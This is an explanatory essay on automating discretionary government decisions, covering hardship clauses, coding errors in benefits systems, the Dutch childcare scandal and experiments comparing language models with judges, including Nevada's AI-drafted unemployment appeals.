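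Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that a law saying a decision-maker "may" do something is a sign that agencies should not automate the decision. Like the Commonwealth Ombudsman, she prefers software that lists the relevant factors and records the official's reasons, but she would also have it record the weight given to each factor. Florida's benefits system already worked partly in this way. When people wanted cash assistance beyond the state's time limit, a worker interviewed them by telephone, decided whether their circumstances amounted to "hardship", and entered the decision in the program.

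### Weights, hardship clauses and referrals

Agencies can also give each factor a weight. Suppose a claimant gets 3 points for being homeless, 2 for having children and 2 for having no savings, and needs at least 4 to keep the payment. A parent without savings keeps it, although neither fact would be enough alone. Mr Osei, who has no savings and no children, gets 2 points and loses his payment.

Adding points for a new job would not fully solve the problem. The job matters much more if the applicant needs the payment to get there than if his employer will pick him up. Somebody also has to decide that having children should count as much as having no savings. Once the agency has fixed every factor and weight, the official has nothing left to decide.

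A general hardship clause, such as one forbidding officials to cancel a payment if this would cause "undue hardship", could cover Mr Osei without mentioning jobs. Officials could then respond to facts that nobody foresaw, but claimants could not easily predict the result, and two officials might disagree about what counts as undue hardship. The clause also gives officials less discretion than a rule saying they "may" cancel a payment. It would not help someone with comfortable savings who missed a morning appointment and turned up that afternoon, even though an official might sensibly think a warning was enough.

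An agency with 10,000 possible cancellations a year may not want to pay people to consider them all. It could set a threshold and send an official only the cases that involve children or a recorded illness. If 1,500 cases qualify, officials can spend an hour on each in the time it would take to spend nine minutes on each of the 10,000. But whoever sets the threshold has to guess which cases will be unusual. Mr Osei is healthy and has no children, so the software cancels his payment. He would need a way to ask for a person to consider his case, as German taxpayers have.

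A threshold is safer if the software can decide only in the claimant's favour, as at Finnish Customs, and an official considers every proposed cancellation. This costs more, but it protects people from losing their income because of circumstances the designers did not foresee.

Finally, caseworkers can refer hard cases to a central team, as Australia's home care programme plans to allow. A team that sees 300 unusual cases a year will notice if 12 involve people about to start work, whereas a caseworker who sees only one probably won't notice a pattern. The team can also tell every office how it decided those cases. However, the team knows Mr Osei only from his file, and a decision that takes three weeks will come too late unless his payment continues in the meantime. The caseworker also has to recognise that his case is unusual and find time to refer it.

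For a decision as serious as cancelling someone's income, the recorded human choice seems the best starting point. The list of exceptions can appear on the official's screen as guidance, and the central team can answer questions and look for patterns. Weights are better suited to lower-stakes decisions, or to deciding which cases an official should see first.

### How programmers change a policy

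All these designs depend on programmers writing code that matches the policy, but Citron found that it often does not. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income limits that no law authorised. It stayed in the system for almost two years after a newspaper reported the problem.

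Most of Citron's examples are misapplied rules, but she also explains why automation is likely to weaken discretion. Programmers like questions with two possible answers. The American food assistance rules limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron thought a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

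Caseworkers in Colorado entered fictitious data to get round the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around them. A caseworker using the second program above could also enter false data, by recording Mr Osei as homeless, but this would make the agency's records inaccurate, as adjusted answers do in home care.

Discretion can also disappear before anyone writes code. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where computer specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Comparing the code with the law later would not reveal this, because the law would already be simpler.

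### When several people code the same law

According to *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language designed for legislation, lawyers at French government agencies usually write a detailed specification, and programmers turn it into code, often without going back to the statute. The language places the legal text next to the code so that lawyers and programmers can work on both together. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, notes that a Catala program matched the official French calculator for family benefits and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program that calculates benefits.

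Pairing a lawyer with a programmer is not enough, however. For *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the American bankruptcy code into a program that would advise people whether they could escape their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. All the teams finished within the five-hour limit.

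One straightforward part of the statute lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and student loans. A court considers each debt separately, but only two of the 15 programs did so correctly, one from each type of team. Some teams thought people could wipe out a debt for fraud by taking out a student loan. Others wrote programs that stopped asking questions once the user mentioned child support, so the user got no advice about student loans.

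The statute also lets a court cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", an open term for which American courts use two different tests. Six of the nine teams without a law student had their programs ask users whether they faced undue hardship, which left a legal question to people poorly placed to answer it. Two teams borrowed a definition from disability law. One left hardship out, so its program's result for every student borrower was that the loan would not be cancelled.

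All six law students recognised the term as ambiguous. One program sent users to a lawyer, but the other five made the test stricter than the courts do. Many of the students replaced the courts' "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a number. Yet courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line, and allow debtors small pleasures such as a pet or a television. The students did not intend to be harsh, but the tests they found that a computer could apply helped fewer people.

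There were only six mixed teams, so this may not be a general tendency. The participants were students or recent graduates working for a few hours, so the results apply better to a weekend coding event than to a tax software company. The computer scientists' confidence is still worrying, because 15 of the 19 would have let court clerks use their program to decide cases, while none of the law students would. In the mixed team that got the structure right, the two members had explained the law and the code to each other, and neither wanted the program to decide cases.

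Experience does not guarantee agreement either. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which three experienced coders separately encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. They chose identical terms at most 10 per cent of the time and never wrote an identical rule. Some of these differences were only in wording, but when the researchers counted entries with the same meaning, the coders still agreed on only about half the terms and 3 per cent of the rules. Bae notes that such coders diverged unless they first agreed on key terms, so an agency should settle its definitions before coding starts.

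Escher and colleagues cite research showing that even speed limits, which look easier to code than copyright or hardship, leave programmers enough discretion for their programs to diverge. The Practical Ethics blog describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to issue speeding tickets, using data from a car on an hour-long commute. If a driver goes over the limit, slows down for two seconds and speeds up again, the programmer has to decide whether that is one offence or two.

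Such decisions often go unnoticed. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examined housing benefit in France. The researchers could not get the official source code, so they rebuilt the calculation themselves. By doing this and talking to the officials who wrote the law, they identified three types of "micro-choices" that nobody had noticed. An agency could adapt this method by having a second team code a provision independently and then reviewing every case where the two programs give different results.

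Two teams that share a misreading will still agree, so Bae tested a program against records that its author had not written. The records were 10,901 annual statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they legally counted as small or medium-sized. Two readings of a disputed provision gave different answers for 189 statements, and the companies followed Bae's reading in 130 of those. Such records are good evidence of how people apply a law, but people may all apply it wrongly, as Centrelink's staff did with income apportionment.

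### Terms that resist a definition

Legislatures make some words vague on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours turning suitable laws into code, but accepts that "reasonable" and "good faith" resist formal definition because "they are supposed to". These terms leave room for context and changing social norms.

In an example from Bae's study, German hospitals must meet minimum volumes for certain treatments. Whether a hospital may continue providing them depends partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about its numbers, a judgment Bae could not encode. Over four years of insurers' decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that could still continue rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program that only compared treatment numbers with the minimum would have been wrong about a growing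 share of these sites.

An agency can still define part of an open term. It could program its software to always accept a hospital stay as a reasonable excuse, provided the software sends the remaining cases to an official instead of refusing them. The law students' poverty line would have done less damage if it had been used only to establish hardship, not to rule it out.

### How officials stop using a choice

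A well-written program can leave officials a choice they hardly ever use. Suppose the agency installs the third program and gives each official 60 cases a day, or about seven and a half minutes per case. "Cancel" takes one click, while "warn" requires a long explanation and a supervisor's approval. Officials will probably cancel in most doubtful cases, even though every option is on the screen. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, a 2026 commentary, argues that a compulsory system can work as a binding rule if it makes a permitted result harder to reach. Each option should therefore take about the same effort.

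When the cases pile up, a manager may ask the programmers for one more line.

```
if no_choice_after(5_days): cancel_payment()
```

The third program now does the same as the first whenever staff are busy. If the line continued the payment instead, the agency would bear the cost of its own delay and have a reason to hire more officials. It might pay some people for longer than it should, but an agency can absorb a few extra weeks of payments more easily than a claimant can go without an income.

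Guidance can harden into a rule without any change to the code. A team leader might write that officials should "usually" cancel unless the claimant is homeless or ill. Trainers turn this into a checklist, auditors criticise anyone who departs from it, and after two years new staff do not know that the guidance said "usually". English law requires officials to listen to anyone with something new to say, and a manager can check whether they still do by reading their recorded reasons. If the reasons for 2,000 decisions include nothing outside the checklist, officials have probably come to treat it as complete.

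Davis's remedies carry this risk, because officials can more easily follow factors mechanically when their agency publishes them and strives for consistency. But keeping the policy secret or vague would be worse, because officials would still develop habits and claimants would not know what those habits were.

### What fixed rules protect

Officials with wider discretion may also treat people less equally. According to Reiss, Davis warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". An official who likes Mr Osei may excuse his forgetfulness as human, while another who dislikes his accent may treat it as contempt for the rules.

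Under a fixed rule, Mr Osei knows after his second missed appointment what the penalty for a third will be. He doesn't have to describe his finances to a stranger or hope that he makes a good impression. If the agency makes a mistake, he can show that the rule required a different result, whereas it is hard to prove that an official used discretion badly.

Citron accepts much of this. She prefers automation where consistency matters more than discretion, or where officials' bias is a greater danger than their trust in computers. She also suggests that programmers' mistakes would tend to help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official repeatedly harms the same group. The bankruptcy experiment gives some reason to doubt this for open terms, since none of the law students made hardship easier to prove. And if a legislature or programmer writes a bias into a rule, the software applies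 the biased rule to everyone.

The need for discretion also depends on how severe a rule's penalty is. If a third missed appointment cost Mr Osei a tenth of one payment, he could probably still get to his new job, and few people would need an exception. An agency that writes a long list of exceptions should ask whether the penalty is too severe.

### Simple rules in Denmark, hardship clauses in the Netherlands

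Denmark chose to write more laws that computers can apply. In 2015 its tax authorities abandoned a debt collection system that had collected some debts unlawfully, partly because the rules it had to apply were complicated. In 2018 the parties in parliament agreed on seven principles for "digital-ready" legislation, and since July of that year ministries have had to assess new bills against them. The principles favour simple rules, objective criteria and definitions that different agencies can share. They also allow for professional judgment where a decision needs it.

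When the Danish parliament adopted an early pension in 2020, it used a simple, objective rule for most people and kept an individual assessment for some of those the rule missed. Under the original terms, people who had worked for 44 years by the age of 61 could retire three years early, and those with 42 years could retire one year early. Officials could count the years without judging how worn out anyone was. A bricklayer with a ruined back and only 40 years of work did not qualify and had to apply for a different pension, for which the authorities assess how much a person can still work.

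Denmark has kept its principles. The European Union has adopted a narrower requirement under the Interoperable Europe Act. Since January 2025, public bodies have had to assess how new requirements for cross-border digital services will affect the exchange of data, but the Act does not require them to replace discretion with fixed rules.

The Netherlands turned towards hardship clauses after a scandal over childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance that covered part of their childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest. For years it reclaimed the entire allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. For example, a mother who received €10,000 and paid €1,800 of the €2,000 she owed would have to repay the whole €10,000. The authority also selected applications for checking with software that treated an applicant's lack of Dutch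 nationality as a sign of risk.

The authority maintained that the law left it no choice, and the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. On this reading, officials had had discretion for years without using it, like the Australian officials who cancelled jobseekers' payments. The mistake harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

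Parliament added a hardship clause to the law on these allowances in 2020, and Dutch courts have since looked more closely at whether a decision's consequences are disproportionate. Changes to the social assistance law that began to take effect in January 2026 give municipalities more room to consider individual circumstances. Compensation for the parents has taken far longer than the government promised.

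A hardship clause would have helped some of these parents, but each would have had to ask for it, and an authority that suspected them of fraud might have refused. A rule that reclaimed only the €200 would have prevented most of the harm without relying on anyone's sympathy. Simplicity alone would not have protected the parents, because a rule that reclaims everything is even easier to code. The Danish principles are useful only if someone also checks what happens under a simple rule to a person who makes a small mistake.

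The Dutch government has also been planning a simpler system, in which it would pay childcare providers directly and largely ignore working parents' incomes. It has postponed the start from 2025 to 2029. Providers would have to account for most of the money, and a mother who was €200 short would no longer owe the state €10,000.

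## Language models that apply open standards

A language model can read Ms Hale's letter and the statute, so an agency can ask it whether her cancelled bus was a good reason without first coding a definition. But this leaves no written definition or list of exceptions for a lawyer to compare with the statute. Choosing a language model is also now an exercise of legal judgment, as Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. If one model would accept Ms Hale's excuse and another would reject it, whoever buys the model in effect decides her case.

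### Checking, drafting and choosing

How much this matters depends on what the agency uses the model for. The safest use is checking human decisions for errors. For example, if a caseworker stops Ms Hale's payment because she missed an appointment on the 12th, the model can flag that her letter gives the date as the 14th. Anyone can confirm this by looking at the letter, and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, as assumed in the food-assistance simulation. A model could also compare a staff manual with the Act. For income apportionment, nobody made that comparison until a senator asked.

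A model can also draft a judgment under an open term, which an official then adopts, changes or rejects. For example, it might write that the cancelled bus was a good reason because the next one came an hour later. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the courtroom version "simulated judgments". The model contributes to the opinion, while the judge controls the reasoning and remains responsible for the decision. Some judges already consult models about open terms. An American appellate judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

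A well-written draft can hide a bad decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports the results of giving the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber to three models from that year, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. The examiners also disliked the judgments the models drafted, and said one "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do much better, but their mistakes may be harder to spot.

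Finally, an agency can let the model choose the outcome. Ms Hale overslept, and because the statute uses the word "may", the model decides whether to warn her or stop her payment. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks AI may replace human decision-makers in private arbitration before it replaces them in courts, and the American Arbitration Association has already built a platform for AI arbitration. But people in arbitration have usually agreed to it, whereas Ms Hale cannot take her claim to a different benefits agency.

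### Judges and models on the same cases

Researchers have compared models with judges by giving both the same invented or altered cases. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the case papers made the defendant seem sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but sympathy influenced the judges instead.

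In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Rewording the instructions did little to make it decide more like the judges. Law students in the same experiment had also followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Since most people would not consider students qualified to be judges, Posner and Saran left open whether following the law more closely made GPT-4o a better or worse judge.

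Some of the human judges' decisions may have been legitimate. A judge can have good grounds for not following a weak precedent, and deciding how much weight it deserves takes judgment. But sympathy for the defendant is not one of those grounds. To the extent that sympathy explains their decisions, the judges were making errors rather than using discretion the law gave them.

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reused an experiment that compares a rule with a standard. In the original, Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), 61 federal judges spent 50 minutes deciding which state's law applied to a car accident case. Some judges were assigned to Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Others were assigned to South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"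 to the dispute. The experiment also varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, with the people involved living in the other state, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5, released in 2025, reached the legally expected result every time, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. There were two states to choose from, so choosing at random would have produced the expected result about 50 per cent of the time.

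A judge in the Wyoming group who chose the other state's law made an error, because the rule left nothing to weigh. The South Dakota group is harder to assess, because a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. Posner and Saran acknowledged this, but counted every departure from the expected result as an error.

The judges' decisions suggest that many of these departures were errors too. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, report that judges in the experiment who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide by the older rule about the place of the accident. That looks more like habit than a weighing of each state's connection to the case. Lawtee Blog attributes the judges' inconsistency partly to sympathy, but Spamann and Klerman found no evidence that sympathy had any effect, though judges did somewhat favour plaintiffs.

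These results are a good argument for having a model check whether an official has applied the right rule. They are weaker evidence about how well a model applies terms like "good reason", because the experiment used facts for which even the standard had an expected answer, and there is no such answer to whether Ms Hale should have walked to her appointment.

### Results from 2026 models

In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases, where courts have to weigh circumstances. For each case, lawyers wrote up three judgments. One was the court's actual decision, a "rigid" one applied the statute and ignored the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one argued from the story without proper legal support. Each model received the evidence, candidate statutes and comparable precedents, then chose a charge and a sentence. The table gives the number of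 cases, out of 128, in which the model's outcome was closest to each judgment.

| Model | Court's decision | Rigid | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The top four models, all commercial, still erred towards rigidity in 39 of their 53 misses, although for Gemini the difference could easily be chance. The bottom three, which anyone can download and run, mostly erred in the other direction. An agency that chose one of these three so that it could keep claimants' files on its own computers might therefore get generous or harsh decisions that have no basis in law and that a reviewer watching for excessive rigidity would not expect.

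GPT-5.6 also gave exactly the court's sentence in 85 per cent of cases, which is surprisingly high given how often judges disagree about sentences. Perhaps the comparable precedents nearly determined the sentence. The courts and agencies had also published recordings of these cases, so some of them might have been in the model's training data, although Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes.

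A sentence that differs from the court's may also be lawful. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and uses the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark. Every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did, which the study presents as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

Suppose five judges would give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years. The average is four, and the judges differ from it by 1.2 years on average. A model that gives four and a half years is closer to the average than four of the five judges. This helps offenders whose sentences would otherwise depend on which judge they got. But if the law permits anything from two to six years, none of the judges made an error, and the model's closeness to the average shows only that its sentence is typical.

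### When written principles leave a choice

An agency might try to control a model by giving it written principles, such as "avoid hardship" and "protect public money". Developers do something similar in alignment, which means training a model to behave as they intend. They often show people, called annotators, two replies to the same message and ask which is better, then train the model on the annotators' choices.

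Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much latitude open standards leave. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and used GPT-4o to label whether each principle supported the first reply in a pair, the second or neither. The principles are in consensus if at least one supports a reply and none supports the other. They conflict if they support different replies. The researchers call the result indifference if no principle supports either reply.

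For example, an annotator compares two replies to a user who asks how to pick a lock. One reply explains and the other refuses. Helpfulness supports the explanation and a principle against assisting crime supports the refusal, so the annotator has to choose between them. If one reply is helpful and the other is useless and insulting, the principles agree. Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary discretion when an annotator picks the insulting reply, against all the principles that apply.

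The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs of replies. Where they agreed, human annotators still chose the reply that the principles disfavoured 28.9 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in another. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, suggests that such choices are better described as misreading or ignoring the principles. That fits the distinction between error and discretion, since an annotator has no discretion to exercise when every relevant principle favours the same reply.

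But both descriptions are unfair to the annotators. Buyl and colleagues took the 21 principles from another project, so nobody had asked the annotators to apply them. The developer of the first dataset had largely told its annotators to use their own intuitions. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some principles required. The 28.9 per cent is therefore not an error rate, unlike the share of benefit payments that an agency calculates wrongly.

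Buyl and colleagues' comparison of priorities is more useful. They used the conflicts to work out how each annotator ranked the principles, then calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order to the humans. Identical rankings would score 0 per cent and random ones about 50. On the first dataset GPT-4o scored 35 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37 and DeepSeek-V3 53, so DeepSeek-V3's priorities were no closer to the humans' than a random ranking. On the second dataset the three models scored between 16 and 25 per cent. The models date from 2024, and later ones may differ.

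A benefits agency could run the same test before relying on a model. It would collect cases where "avoid hardship" and "protect public money" conflict, and compare how often the model and experienced officials prioritise avoiding hardship. Razeghi warns that tests with fixed options cannot show what a model would do if it could respond freely. A model that must label Ms Hale's excuse "good" or "not good" cannot ask when the next bus ran, as a sensible official might.

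### Nevada's drafted appeal decisions

Nevada has gone further than most agencies in using a model to draft benefits decisions. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state official called a referee holds a video hearing. Software transcribes the hearing, and a Google model compares the transcript with state and federal law and earlier cases and recommends a decision, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The referee then checks the findings and the law. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* explains that Nevada connected an existing model to a database of its unemployment law and past appeals rather than training a new one.

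The project has taken longer than the state expected. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the $2.6 million contract, approved in August 2024, required the model to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, the model sometimes cited the wrong law or missed information in the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems.

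Those were plain errors, but some appeals depend on an open term such as "good cause". Suppose a woman quit because her employer moved her to night shifts and she could not find childcare, and the referee must decide whether she had good cause. If the state worker who grades the draft disagrees with it, the draft may not be wrong, because another referee might have agreed. A single figure of 90 per cent combines wrong citations with differences of opinion. The state should count these separately and test how often two referees agree on the same appeal. Testing against old appeals has another weakness, because a model that repeated an old misreading of the law would pass.

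If every disagreement were a real error, a 90 per cent success rate would mean 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 appeals. If referees caught 60 of them, 40 people or employers would get a wrong decision. The referee's check matters more because a later court has limited power to repeat it. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. It also reports scholars' concern that staff may feel pressure to approve drafts quickly.

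The promised savings depend on that speed. Officials say the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a referee working alone needs between ten minutes and several hours. Human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, so an appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes. This could save hours on a complicated case, but a simple one might take longer than before. If managers expected every appeal to take less time, referees could meet that expectation only by reading less.

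Referees have one advantage over most people who review software's decisions, because they have heard the witnesses. They could take just a minute or two at the end of the hearing to write down a provisional decision before opening the draft.

In March 2026 the agency expected to start using the tool within weeks, according to a Nevada Independent report that Arab Times also carried, as *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, describes the tool as already in use and objects that claimants cannot opt out and may not know about it. Nevada does not appear to have published any results from live appeals.

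Utah gives its model a smaller role. The tool prompts claimants for missing information and prepares summaries and timelines, and adjudicators decide the claims, according to the supplier's announcement, Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026). A summary can still mislead by leaving something out, but the adjudicator does not start from a finished decision. The tool can also prompt the woman on night shifts to describe what childcare she tried to find.

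### Whether a model can hold discretion

If a language model almost always made the same decisions as good officials, supporters of automation could fairly say that claimants would get the same results sooner and would no longer depend on which official handled their case. Most of the bail judges that researchers studied did worse than an algorithm much simpler than a language model, so a human decision-maker does not always benefit the person being judged.

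However, matching officials' decisions is a limited test. A model that matched Centrelink's staff would have apportioned income unlawfully. Nobody had foreseen Mr Osei's new job, so there might be no comparable past decisions to match. Where a warning and a stopped payment are both lawful, agreement with most officials does not show that anyone considered the choice for this person.

Posner has three objections to replacing judges with models. First, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Second, courts belong to a complicated system of hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. Third, models learn from the official story in published opinions, which differs from how judges actually decide. The first and third objections partly weaken each other, because if judges' published reasons are not their real ones either, models are not unusual in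 this respect. An appeal requires stated reasons that another court can test, and a model can supply those.

The better objection is that even a perfect imitation of an official's decision is not an exercise of the official's power, just as a perfect forgery of a bank manager's signature does not authorise a payment. But a legislature can delegate discretion to a model, so the dispute is over whether it should. Australian law already treats some computer decisions as the Secretary's own, while section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act would rule out full automation of a discretionary choice, however accurate the model.

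Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that panellists agreed it is inappropriate to hand a judge's decisions to a model. Posner gives a reason that applies to agencies too. In a case that could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A tribunal can ask an official why she did not give a warning, and her superiors can retrain her or take away her power. Nobody can hold a model responsible in this way. Having an official sign whatever the model drafts is little better, since she can be blamed for a choice she did not make.

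Following Green, agencies could make a senior official answer for the model's instructions, tests and results. Every agency that uses a model should do this, but that official will never hear from Mr Osei. A legislature could reasonably let a model accept excuses and continue payments by itself, as Finnish Customs does with some requests. But the decision to stop someone's income should stay with an official who has the legal power to choose, has heard from the person, and has reached a view before reading the draft.
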